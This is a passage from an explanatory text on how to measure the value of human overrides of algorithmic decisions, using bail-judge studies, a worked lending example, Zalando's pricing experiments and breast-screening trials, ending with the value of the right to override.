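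The averages make the result about chance easier to believe. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. If the average for everyone is 14.7 percent, then only about 9 percent of the people judges detained would have committed misconduct had they been released. On these figures, the people judges detained were safer on average than the people they released. The 9 percent is rough, since changing the 14.7 by one point would move it by about 6 points.

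Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released people from 15.9 to 14.7 percent. But the number of people who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants, because more people would be released. Their main comparison avoids this ambiguity because the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, so the one with the lower rate also has fewer people who commit misconduct.

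Matching release rates matters less for the city's average than for individual judges, whose release rates ran from just above 70 to over 95 percent. At the cutoff in use, the algorithm would have released about 84 percent of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 percent. The judges as a group released slightly fewer people and had a misconduct rate about 2 points higher. They therefore also did worse than the algorithm at its deployed cutoff, so a badly placed cutoff cannot explain the result.

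The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the judges who did not beat the algorithm lowered their release rates by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the rates of those who did beat it barely changed. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be among the judges who beat the algorithm.

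Judges who did well relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. This suggests that a court could gain by leaving discretion with some judges and limiting it for others, but the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to tell reliably which judges belong in which group.

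Angelova and colleagues caution that judges might choose a different release rate if they used the algorithm. A judge who releases 75 percent of defendants may be cautious because she finds it hard to tell who is dangerous, and she might release 90 percent if she had a ranking she trusted. The matched-rate comparison holds her at 75 percent, so it measures how well she picks people at that rate and leaves out any gain from releasing more.

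### The earlier matched-rate comparison

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning algorithm on bail records and simulated letting it decide whom to jail. If it had jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did, it would have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, it could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The researchers also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to help deal with the missing outcomes for jailed defendants.

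The lender could match the algorithm to the reviewer on approvals, on defaults, or on each in turn. When matched to the reviewer's 650 approvals, the algorithm has 5 fewer defaults. To match the reviewer's 35 defaults, the lender would add back some of the 50 applicants the algorithm had cut. If the best 15 of them included 5 who would default, adding those 15 back would give the algorithm 665 approvals and 35 defaults, so it would make 15 more good loans than the reviewer with the same number of defaults.

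The results of Kleinberg and colleagues are the upper end of what their simulations found, and they describe judges who did not have the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite the study as evidence about a judge working alone. The study is therefore relevant to whether an algorithm should replace judges, but it cannot show the value of judges' overrides after they have seen a recommendation.

The later study links the two. Angelova and colleagues built an algorithm of the same type for their city and compared it with the simple points system that the judges saw. The algorithm lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent. Most of the judges' shortfall therefore already appeared in the comparison with the points system, which someone could add up by hand.

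### What a default costs

The as-deployed comparison can change sign with the cost of an error. The 50 overrides to approve brought 45 repaid loans and 5 defaults, so they were worth 45 − 5*c*. The 100 overrides to decline avoided *k* defaults and gave up 100 − *k* repaid loans, so they were worth *ck* − (100 − *k*). Together the overrides were worth

*c*(*k* − 5) − (55 − *k*).

At *k* = 10 this is 5*c* − 45, so the overrides pay only if *c* exceeds 9, meaning a default costs the lender more than $9,000. The algorithm alone would have made 660 good loans and 40 bad ones, while the reviewed system made 615 and 35. The reviewer gave up 45 good loans to avoid 5 bad ones, or 9 good loans for each bad one.

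| Defaults among the 100 declined (*k*) | Overrides pay if a default costs more than |
|---|---|
| 5 | never |
| 10 | $9,000 |
| 15 | $4,000 |
| 20 | about $2,300 |
| 30 | $1,000 |

At *k* = 5 no cost is high enough, because the overrides avoid no defaults on balance and give up 50 good loans.

The lender cannot choose *c* freely. On a loan that earns $1,000 if repaid, a loss above $9,000 is possible only if the sum lent plus the cost of trying to recover it exceeds $9,000. But *c* is rarely a single accounting figure, because it depends on how much of the loan the lender usually recovers and whether the lender counts the cost of staff time and of holding capital against bad debts.

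If defaults cost more than the lender thought, its cutoff was too loose, and it should tighten the cutoff before giving the reviewer credit. A loan is worth making only if the chance of default is below 1/(1 + *c*), which is 20 percent when *c* is 4 and 10 percent when *c* is 9. A manager who defends the overrides by arguing that defaults cost more than the accounts suggest therefore has to apply the higher cost to the cutoff too. The next table returns to *k* = 20 and varies the cost.

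| Loss from a default (*c*) | Algorithm, current cutoff | Reviewer | Algorithm, matched cutoff | Overrides, as deployed | Reviewer, matched rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 550 | 545 | 560 | −5 | −15 |
| 4 | 450 | 475 | 500 | +25 | −25 |
| 9 | 200 | 300 | 350 | +100 | −50 |

*Thousands of dollars a month, with 20 defaults among the 50 lowest-scored approvals.*

As defaults become more expensive, the reviewer looks steadily better against the deployed algorithm and steadily worse against the matched one. Both columns are correct, because a higher cost makes it more important to refuse weak applicants, but the score would choose them better than the reviewer does.

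Matching the rates keeps the cost of an error from affecting the sign of the difference only if all errors of one kind are equally costly. The reviewer's 35 defaults might be on small loans and the algorithm's 30 on large ones, in which case the reviewer could have lost less money. The lender would then have to compare the dollars lost instead of the number of defaults.

Bail has the same difficulty, since missing a court date is less serious than committing a violent crime. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent violence, and a measure that counts both equally would make that judge look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis for each type of misconduct separately and found similar results. They also weighted each type of offence by the lowest available estimate of its cost to society. By that measure, 91 percent of judges did worse than the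 algorithm, as did more than 90 percent of the judges they had rated as probably weak.

### Aims that the score leaves out

People who override an algorithm may care about outcomes it does not predict. A loan officer might approve a shopkeeper with a poor score because the shop's deposits are worth more to the bank than the loan. A judge might release a parent whose children would otherwise go into care. If the comparison counts only defaults or misconduct, these decisions look like mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues treat this as one of the main difficulties in comparing judges with an algorithm. They give violent crime and racial inequity as examples of other things judges may care about.

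The bail study's reply is that the law gives judges in that city only one permissible aim, which is to release the great majority of defendants while keeping misconduct as low as possible. Judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only where these bear on the risk, and they receive explicit instructions that other objectives cannot justify a decision. A judge who has some other reason for detaining safer defendants while releasing more dangerous ones still falls short of what the law asks.

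This reply is strong on whether judges are doing their legal job but weaker on why they fall short. Angelova and colleagues concede that if judges pursue aims other than those the law sets, the shortfall shows that they underperform their mandate, not that they predict badly. They looked for signs of other aims and found few. When they split the defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

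Racial fairness was the most plausible aim competing with accuracy. The researchers compared how often each judge released white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm. If judges were giving up accuracy for fairness, the fairer judges should have been less accurate, but judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness.

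The legal argument does not extend far beyond bail hearings. Angelova and colleagues note that judges at sentencing and college admissions officers may pursue several aims. Most lenders are also free to value a customer's other business. In such settings the analyst can ask how much the aim left out of the payoff would have to be worth to change the result. At *k* = 20, the lender's reviewer is $25,000 a month behind the matched algorithm, so the deposits, goodwill and other benefits from the reviewer's choices would have to be worth more than that. If the lender can measure these benefits, they belong in the payoff.

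The city's law does not specify how to weigh releasing people against preventing misconduct. The matched-rate comparison does not need such a weighting because it holds the number of releases fixed, but it therefore cannot show whether the judges' release rates were right.

### Opposite verdicts on bail judges

The Dane County trial and the mid-Atlantic study both compare the algorithm alone with judges who had seen a recommendation. In Dane County the algorithm never did better than the judges, but in the mid-Atlantic city it did better than nine judges in ten.

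| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's cutoff | Reset to match each judge's release rate | As the county's formula set it, stricter than the judge |
| Strict decision | Detention, including for unpaid bail | Cash bail, whether or not the person paid |
| What counts as an error | Misconduct by people on release, at a fixed release rate | A new offence after a signature bond, or cash bail for someone who would not have offended |
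| Judges | 62 | Possibly only a few |
| What the judge had | A printed report, usually before a hearing of under five minutes | A police officer's sworn statement and the lawyers' remarks, besides the tool |

The cutoff could account for much of the Dane County result. In the formula for the tool's extra errors, 92 − 2*r* + 2*u*, the 92 is the number of extra people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, 335 against the judge's 243. If the cutoff matched the judge's rate, that term would be zero, and the comparison would depend only on whether the judge or the tool was better at picking out the offenders. The trial compared the judge with the tool as deployed, which doesn't settle which was better at that.

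The choice of error measure matters in Dane County as well. The tool was clearly worse there only in false positives, so someone who counted only crimes by people on signature bonds would have found no clear difference.

Neither explanation accounts for the mid-Atlantic result. The judges there also did worse than the algorithm at its deployed cutoff, and they still do worse when errors are counted as in Dane County. For every 100 defendants, the judges released about 13 people who committed misconduct and 70 who did not, while the deployed algorithm would have released about 12 and 73. By the trial's formula, the judges made about 4.5 more errors per 100 defendants. They did worse on both kinds of error, so no weighting of the two would favor them.

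The remaining factor is the setting, which differed greatly. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the printed report before hearing from anyone. They rarely asked the defendant a question, prosecutors were almost never present, and public defenders added little. These judges therefore had few facts that the algorithm lacked. The Dane County judge also had the police statement and the lawyers' remarks, and could use that information when deciding whether to override the algorithm.

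The mid-Atlantic city built its own algorithm, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. Dane County adopted a tool developed elsewhere, which Griffin and colleagues suspect did not classify risk well there.

The number of judges studied could by itself change a study's conclusion. A researcher who studied one judge drawn at random from the mid-Atlantic city would have had about a one in ten chance of picking someone who beat the algorithm, and would then have reported that human discretion helped. The design of the Dane County trial doesn't show whether its judges resemble that city's best tenth or its typical judge.

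## Measuring the value of particular overrides

Angelova and colleagues had to infer how detained defendants would have behaved from the records of more lenient judges. An organisation that controls its own decisions can observe the missing outcomes through randomized blocking. It lets people override the algorithm as usual, then carries out the recommendation anyway in a random share of the overridden cases. This measures the value of particular overrides, which is the difference in payoff between the human's decision and the recommendation in the overridden cases.

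### How to run a blocking trial

The organisation first decides which overrides the trial will cover. The lender in the example needs to block only overrides to decline. It already knows what its overrides to approve were worth, so blocking those would cost money and reveal nothing new. A shop whose managers override recommended prices cannot work out the value of any of those overrides from its records, so the trial should cover them all. The shop also needs to compare the overrides it blocks with those it leaves in place. The lender does not need a comparison group, because a declined application always earns nothing.

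The organisation must next choose the unit of randomization, meaning what it draws lots for. The lender can draw lots for each application, as long as one loan does not affect another. A shop testing discounts should draw lots for groups of similar products, because customers compare products. If it blocks the discount on one pair of black boots while a similar pair goes on sale, some customers will switch to the discounted pair, and the comparison will exaggerate how much the discount raised sales. In either case, the draw should stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded a decision, so that it cannot influence which recommendations the reviewer overrides.

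Reviewers who know that some of their overrides will not take effect may take less care over them or override more often to compensate, and the trial would then no longer measure their ordinary overrides. Keeping the trial secret avoids this, but that is hard when an officer can see a declined applicant's name among the borrowers. A lender could tell reviewers about the trial without saying which cases it affects, and could promise not to hold the outcomes of blocked overrides against them. Measuring how reviewers change their behaviour when their decisions carry less weight requires randomizing the right to override itself.

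The trial has to run until it has blocked enough overrides and their outcomes are known. A shop sees the effect of a price within days. The lender might collect its cases in a few months and then wait two years to learn who defaulted. A trial that stops early can also miss later costs. A shop that blocks a discount earns more on each item it sells, but may have to clear the unsold stock at a bigger discount after the trial ends.

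Some overrides should never enter a trial. If a program recommends penicillin and the doctor chooses another drug because the patient mentions an allergy, carrying out the recommendation could kill the patient. A court that blocked a judge's decision to detain would release someone the judge thought dangerous. Even the lender's trial gives loans to people who a reviewer thought could not repay them, and defaulting may leave them worse off than being refused. From December 2027, a lender in the European Union would also have to reconcile its trial with Article 14 of the AI Act, because the trial suspends the reviewer's power to override in some cases.

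As a safeguard, a trial can let reviewers exempt an override when they see a risk of serious harm. The trial then measures only the remaining overrides. Its result could understate the value of overrides as a whole, because reviewers will tend to exempt the ones they are surest about, which may be the most valuable. If the lender's reviewer suspected fraud in 10 of the 100 overrides to decline and exempted them, those ten alone would still leave a worst-case range $50,000 wide.

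### The lender blocks half of its overrides to decline

Suppose the lender approves a random 50 of the 100 applicants whom its reviewer declined against the recommendation, and 5 of them default. The other 50 resemble them on average, so about 5 of those would have defaulted too, and *k* is about 10. The month's overrides were then worth 5 × 10 − 75 = −25, a loss of $25,000.

Chance could have put more or fewer of the bad risks among the 50. For these particular 100 applicants, a 95 percent confidence interval for *k* runs from 5 to 18, which puts the value of the overrides between −$50,000 and +$15,000. The interval is wider for the applicants that reviewers will decline in future months. Five defaults in 50 loans are consistent with a default rate from about 3 to 22 percent, which puts the value of a typical month's overrides between −$58,000 and +$34,000.

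Before the trial, the range was −$75,000 to +$425,000. The trial has ruled out the large gains, but the lender still cannot be sure that the overrides lose money, because the break-even rate of 15 percent lies inside both intervals. The lender would need to block about 360 overrides, or about seven months' worth at 50 a month, to have a four-in-five chance of telling a true rate of 10 percent from the break-even rate.

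The blocked overrides in the example earned the lender 25, since 45 repaid loans brought in 45 and 5 defaults lost 20. In general, the 50 loans earn 50 − 2.5*k* on average, which is zero at *k* = 20 and a loss of 50 at *k* = 40. The trial is therefore expensive only if the reviewers are good at spotting bad risks. A cautious lender could block 10 overrides a month instead, but collecting 360 would take three years.

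### Zalando's two pricing experiments

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers, has run two blocking trials on the prices its managers set. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Three of the four researchers work for Zalando, and the fourth, Tobias Werner, works at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Werner's CV lists the study as a working paper submitted to a journal.

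Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels. It then picks the discount, between 0 and 70 percent, with the highest forecast profit within limits such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, see this discount and can set a deeper one. They always choose a single discount for all countries, whereas the software sets one for each. Prices set by managers accounted for about 7 percent of daily price observations, 15 percent of revenue and 7 percent of profit.

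The first experiment was a pilot. To limit the commercial risk, Zalando ranked the proposed overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the software's price and the manager's, and included only the lower-ranked half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. It grouped the products into 5,593 clusters designed to keep customers from switching between clusters. For 15 days, it blocked every override in a randomly chosen half of the clusters and let the overrides stand in the rest, without telling the category managers.

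Blocking raised prices by about 36 percent (the paper reports the change in logarithms and rounds it to 30 percent). Revenue fell by 60 percent, but profit rose by 237 percent. To get the profit figure, Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the absolute value of profit with the overrides in place. They note that profit with the overrides was positive for one half of the pilot's items and negative for the other, presumably the lower-ranked half. If so, the pilot's items lost money overall under the managers' discounts, and blocking turned every €100 of loss into about €137 of profit.

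The second experiment covered the whole assortment, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. Zalando randomized all the products before anyone knew which ones managers would override, and blocked every override in the treatment group regardless of its ranking. The table shows the effect of blocking overrides in each experiment.

| Items compared | Change in revenue | Change in profit | Standard error of the profit figure, in points |
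|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: lower-ranked half of overrides | −60% | +237% | 30 |
| Full experiment: lower-ranked half of overrides | −21% | +10.5% | 10 |
| Full experiment: higher-ranked half of overrides | −51% | −32% | 11 |
| Full experiment: all overridden items | −38% | −13% | 8.5 |
| Full experiment: whole assortment | −3.7% | −3.6% | 2.8 |

In the full experiment, blocking price changes by Zalando's managers had no statistically significant effect on the profit from overridden items. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 29 percent to a rise of 4 percent, so the overrides may have been worth a good deal, and the experiment gives no reason to block them. The pilot on its own suggests that Zalando should block them, largely because it left out the higher-ranked half of overrides, where managers' discounts raised profit.

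The choice of overrides does not fully explain why the two experiments' results differ. The lower-ranked half in the full experiment is the same class of overrides as the pilot's, yet blocking it raised profit by only 10.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but sample size cannot account for the whole gap with the pilot, because even the top of the interval is about 30 percent. The managers' discounts were more than twice as deep in the pilot, and a deep discount on a slow-selling product can easily push its price below cost. The two experiments also covered different countries, and the full experiment counted only overrides that had passed a further round of approval.

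Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should use the ranking to block the overrides expected to do badly and allow the rest. The ranking seems informative, because the effect of blocking on profit was 43 points lower in the higher-ranked half, with a standard error of about 15 points by a rough calculation that treats the halves as independent. The evidence for keeping the higher-ranked overrides is stronger than the evidence for blocking the lower-ranked ones, which comes almost entirely from the pilot.

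Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Category managers often cut a price because they see too much stock building up. Blocking the overrides reduced sales of the affected items by 39 percent in the full experiment and 65 percent in the pilot, but the study did not track the unsold stock. If Zalando later had to clear it at a heavy discount, the figures above understate the value of the managers' overrides.

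The researchers believe, but did not test, that managers' best overrides work by going beyond the limits that keep the software from making sudden or extreme price changes. If they are right, the managers were partly making up for cautious limits, much as the lender's reviewer made up for a loose cutoff. Zalando might then get some of the same profit by relaxing the limits where the forecast is reliable.

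### Averaging over all cases, overridden cases or a class of overrides

A report on the value of overrides can average over all cases, only the overridden cases, or a chosen class of overrides. At *k* = 10, the lender's overrides lose $25 per application, or $167 per override. Overrides to decline lose $500 each, and overrides to approve gain $500 each. All four figures come from the same month and reviewer.

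Multiplying the average effect over overridden cases by the share of cases overridden gives the average effect over all cases. Managers at Zalando overrode about 7 percent of items, so a gain of €1 per overridden item is a gain of 7 cents per item in the assortment. Percentage changes need to be weighted by the overridden items' share of total profit or revenue, because those items do not bring in the same amounts as the others. The overridden items also accounted for 7 percent of profit, so a 12.7 percent fall in their profit would lower Zalando's total profit by 0.9 percent. They accounted for 15 percent of revenue, so a 38 percent fall in their revenue would lower total revenue by 5.7 percent, whereas weighting by their 7 percent share of items would give 2.7 percent.

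The 7 percent figure is uncertain. Overridden items make up only about 2 percent of the observations in the whole-assortment analysis, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The average over all cases is the difference in policy value, so it suits someone deciding whether to keep the override policy. It is a poor way to find out whether the overrides are any good, because items that weren't overridden add noise and almost no information about the overrides. The whole-assortment estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points. If overridden items bring in 7 percent of profit, that error corresponds to 40 points on those items. Zalando analysed them separately and got a standard error of 8.5 points.

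An average over a class of overrides is useful when the organisation could treat that class differently, as Zalando could with the overrides its forecast ranked low. The organisation has to define the class from facts known before the outcomes. If the lender picked the branch whose blocked overrides had done worst in its trial and reported that branch's average, part of the bad result would be bad luck, and the next trial would probably show a smaller loss.

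### When blocking changes the other prices

Cases where the human and the algorithm agree drop out of the comparison only if the algorithm would make the same recommendations without human overrides. This condition failed at Zalando. In the full experiment, blocking overrides raised the price of the overridden items by about 15 percent. If other prices had stayed the same, the average price in the treatment group would have risen by roughly 0.3 to 1 percent, depending on whether overrides covered 2 or 7 percent of items. Instead it fell by 0.3 percent, so the items that managers had not touched must have become about 0.6 to 1.4 percent cheaper.

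Huelden and colleagues believe the software was balancing the overall price level in the treatment group. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a set of slides on Zalando's pricing, describes a likely mechanism. The software has to meet targets for revenue, profit and average discount in each country. When blocking removes the managers' discounts, the average discount drops, and the software can return to its target by discounting other products.

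The comparison restricted to overridden items misses this adjustment. The whole-assortment comparison includes it, but is too imprecise to show whether the lower prices elsewhere helped or hurt profit. Both comparisons could also miss an effect on the control group. If the software balanced prices across a whole country instead of within the treatment group, blocking would have changed prices in the control group too, and the difference between the groups would not show that change. A lender could have the same problem if it had a monthly lending target and loosened its cutoff whenever reviewers declined too many applicants.

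Overrides can also affect an algorithm's later recommendations. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consulting firm's summary of research by its adviser Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, points out that a manager's price changes the sales data from which the algorithm learns. A discount this month changes next month's demand forecasts, including those for products that nobody overrides. A trial of 13 or 15 days cannot measure this effect. An organisation would have to run two versions of the algorithm for months, one trained on data with overrides and the other on data without them.

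### Verifying disagreements instead of blocking them

Blocking is unnecessary when the truth about a case does not depend on the decision. For example, whether a woman has breast cancer does not depend on how anyone reads her mammogram. A hospital can therefore collect the cases in which the radiologist and the software disagreed and settle each one with a more definitive test. It doesn't need to test the cases in which they agreed, since those cancel out in the comparison.

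Breast-screening researchers use a version of this called a paired-reader design, in which people and software read every mammogram without seeing one another's conclusions. In one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further examination (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If doctors still suspected cancer after that examination, they took a biopsy.

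Readers flagged 6,002 women, of whom 1,716 were recalled after a consensus discussion, and biopsies confirmed 269 cancers. Two radiologists would have found 250 of these, one radiologist and the software 261, and the software alone 246. Since only women with a positive reading had follow-up tests, Dembrower and colleagues could not calculate what share of all cancers each combination caught. They could still compare the combinations, because a cancer that all three readers missed is absent from every count.

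The overrides came at the consensus discussion, where radiologists could see the software's score and marked region and could dismiss the flag. Earlier disagreements between the initial readers were not overrides, because the radiologists had not yet seen the software's reading. The figure of 246 includes only the cancers that people agreed to investigate, so it does not describe an algorithm-alone policy. Without human review, all 3,162 of the software's flags would have led to recalls, almost twice the 1,629 under ordinary double reading.

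The radiologists dismissed nearly all the flags that came from the software alone. A later German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), covers the same step in a single screening unit with six sites. Another program read 15,356 mammograms alongside two radiologists, again with a consensus discussion for any flag. The counts below are the published totals for all three readers minus those for the two radiologists.

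| Women flagged only by the software | Stockholm | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,898 | 861 |
| Recalled after consensus discussion | 87 | 149 |
| Cancers found | 19 | 10 |
| Dismissed without further tests | 1,811 | 712 |

News reports on a follow-up analysis of the Stockholm data show that the radiologists treated other flags differently depending on their source. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2 percent of women flagged by a single radiologist and 4.6 percent of those flagged by the software alone, yet cancer was found in 3.4 percent of the first group's recalls and 22 percent of the second's. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar contrast for pairs of readers. In consensus discussion, the radiologists recalled 360 of 629 women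 flagged by two radiologists and 244 of 632 flagged by one radiologist and the software. Among the women recalled, the cancer rates were 2.5 and 25 percent, respectively.

The 22 percent cancer rate applies only to the 87 women whom the radiologists recalled, who looked the most worrying, so it doesn't show that the radiologists trusted the software too little. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that they did, because the radiologists knew that two colleagues had already seen nothing suspicious in the images. But the value of the dismissals depends on the 1,811 women whom nobody examined further. If 1 percent of them had cancer, the dismissals missed 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 that the software's flags uncovered.

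Judging from the German figures, the rate may have been lower. The radiologists there recalled 17 percent of the women flagged only by the software, nearly four times the Stockholm share, but found cancer in about the same share of those flagged, 1.2 percent compared with 1.0. Recalling many more women does not seem to have found many more cancers. This evidence is weak because the two studies used different software on different populations, and the German women had more cancer overall.

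Recalling a random sample of the dismissed women would answer the question more directly, but a useful sample would require many extra recalls. Recalling one in ten of the women dismissed in Stockholm would mean about 180 extra recalls and, at a cancer rate of 1 percent, would find about two cancers, too few for a reliable estimate. Recalling all the dismissed women would have doubled the number of women called back, most of whom would not have had cancer. Some screening programmes use a lighter check. Lehnen and colleagues describe a study by Ng and colleagues in which one extra radiologist reviewed each mammogram that only the software had flagged, which raised cancer detection by 7 percent. This check still doesn't show whether the dismissed women had cancer.

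Researchers can instead wait to see who develops symptoms. Cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds are called interval cancers. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to count them, including among women whose flags the consensus discussion had dismissed. The follow-up will reveal some mistaken dismissals, but not the slow-growing cancers that stay hidden until the next round. Lehnen and colleagues did not follow women long enough to count interval cancers.

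Slow-growing cancers also make a verified disagreement harder to interpret, because a biopsy shows whether a flagged woman has cancer but not whether finding it helped her. Of the 10 cancers that only the software found in the German study, one had not spread beyond the milk ducts and the other nine were of a type that usually grows slowly. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these might never have harmed the patient. The software missed 13 cancers, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

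A paired-reader study cannot show whether one combination of readers leaves fewer interval cancers than another, however long the follow-up, because a woman could be recalled on any reader's flag, including that of a reader outside the combination being assessed. To make that comparison, researchers have to randomize the women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) did so in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, comparing ordinary double reading with a system in which software decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas for them. The rate of interval cancers with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval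 Cancer Rate*. Because the trial compared whole systems, its result cannot show which of the radiologists' disagreements with the software were mistakes.

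## Measuring the value of the right to override

Blocking some overrides at random, or settling disagreements with a biopsy, shows whether particular overrides were good. An organisation deciding whether to let its staff override at all needs to know the value of the override option, which is the difference in policy value between granting the right to override and withholding it, including all side effects and costs. The option can be worth less than the overrides themselves, because someone has to review every case to find the few worth changing. It can also be worth more, because it may protect the organisation when the algorithm breaks down.

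### The cost of reviewing every case

Suppose again that *k* is 20, so that the lender's 150 overrides gained $25,000 in the month. To make them, the reviewer had to read all 1,000 applications, which cost $40,000 at $40 a file. The option is therefore worth −$15,000 a month. The average override gained $167 but cost $267 in reading time. The 850 applications on which the reviewer and the algorithm agreed add nothing to the gain, but the lender still pays for their review.

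The $40 should reflect the best other use of the reviewer's time, which may be worth more than the wage. Buyers who restock products at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, have traditionally been free to ignore an algorithm's recommendations, according to *AI vs. human buyers*. That abstract describes a study of a new system whose recommendations are final. Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers* reports that the algorithms did best on slow-moving items such as toilet brushes. Leaving those items to the algorithms also lets buyers concentrate on the products that sell every day.

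People who keep the right to override an algorithm still get some of the time savings. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* studied a chain that gave some of its stores a system that recommends orders. Managers could adjust the recommendations, and often did so for popular items, but their daily ordering time still fell by 36.5 percent. Taking away their right to make adjustments could save at most the remaining 63.5 percent.

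Delay also costs the lender money. If review takes two days and 10 applicants who would have repaid accept a faster offer elsewhere, the lender loses another $10,000 and the option is worth −25.

### Effects on the cases that nobody overrides

A reviewer who can change decisions has a reason to read files closely, phone applicants and correct mistakes in the paperwork. These habits can improve results even when the reviewer follows the recommendation. But a reviewer may also read less closely because the algorithm has already assessed the applicant.

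How an organisation presents the right to override can affect the decisions people make with it. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. A lender that measured the value of the right under one set of instructions might get a different result under another.

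Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. If an organisation cannot force its staff to follow recommendations, they may therefore stop using the algorithm when they cannot override it. If the lender's reviewers would then decide alone, withholding the right would leave the lender with the human-alone value of 340. Reviewers would have to read the files either way, so that cost would cancel, and the right to override would be worth 475 − 340 = +135.

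The algorithm's settings may also depend on whether people can override it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) develops recommendations for people who follow them only some of the time, and these can differ from the decisions that would be best if everyone complied. A lender that withdrew the right to override should therefore reconsider its cutoff. In the earlier example with a loose cutoff, the algorithm alone earned 500 at *k* = 20 once the lender had tightened the cutoff. Compared with that, the right to override is worth 475 − 500 − 40 = −65.

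Applicants can also respond to the right to override. Someone with an unusual income may apply only if a person will look at the file, and a broker may learn which officers are easiest to persuade. The lender may also seek different customers. A set of slides by Chen and colleagues, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, describes a Chinese lender to small businesses that used officers alone from 2016 to 2020 and AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then added officers who decide with the AI's recommendations. The lender brought officers back partly to reach more clients whose applications might depend on soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database. When the right to override brings in different applicants, a comparison that covers only the old applicants misses part of the right's value.

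### Insurance against rare faults

In one month out of 50, a broken identity check causes the lender's algorithm to approve 250 fraudulent applications, each of which would lose $4,000. The reviewer spots them all and saves the lender $1 million, an average of $20,000 a month over the 50 months. In thousands of dollars a month, the option is worth 25 − 40 + 20 = +5.

A short trial would almost certainly give the wrong value. There is an 89 percent chance that a six-month trial will contain no such fault, in which case the estimated value of the option would be −15. If one fault did occur, averaging the 1,000 over six months would give an estimate of about +152. The lender would have to wait 35 months for an even chance of seeing a fault, and more than 12 years for a 95 percent chance. The sign of the option's value also depends on the exact frequency of faults. The option is worth +5 at one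 fault in 50 months but −5 at one in 100, and the lender's history is too short to distinguish the two.

The lender can instead estimate this term separately, using the frequency of faults, the loss from each fault, and the share of that loss that a reviewer would prevent. It might take the frequency from the records of many lenders. To measure the share, it could add deliberately faulty recommendations to the reviewers' files and stop any bad loans before paying them out. At one fault in 50 months, the option breaks even if reviewers prevent three-quarters of the loss.

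Whether real reviewers would do that well is uncertain. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a study of a child maltreatment hotline in which staff were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when it was mistaken. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is much less hopeful, arguing that people are generally bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's output and deciding when to override it. It gives the example of police officers who followed incorrect advice from algorithms even though they didn't have to. It also cites research showing that automating part of a job can erode the skills people need for the rest. A reviewer may therefore be unprepared for the first bad month after four years of sound recommendations.

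The value of this insurance also depends on the alternatives. Approvals would jump from 700 to 950 in the month of the fault, and a simple automatic alarm could detect that. If the alarm worked as well as the reviewer, the lender would have the same protection without reading every file, and the 20 would not count toward the value of the right to override.

### Randomizing the right itself

An organisation can measure how the right to override affects behaviour by granting it to randomly chosen workers, sites or periods and withholding it from the rest. It then compares the two groups' total results across all cases, overridden or not, and subtracts the cost of review. Workers who have the right but never use it stay in the comparison, because having it still takes up their time.

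The organisation must first decide what workers without the right to override will do during the trial. If the lender would stop reviewing files once it removed the right, the reviewers without it should do other work. If they keep reading files without being able to change anything, the trial won't count the time saved by ending reviews.

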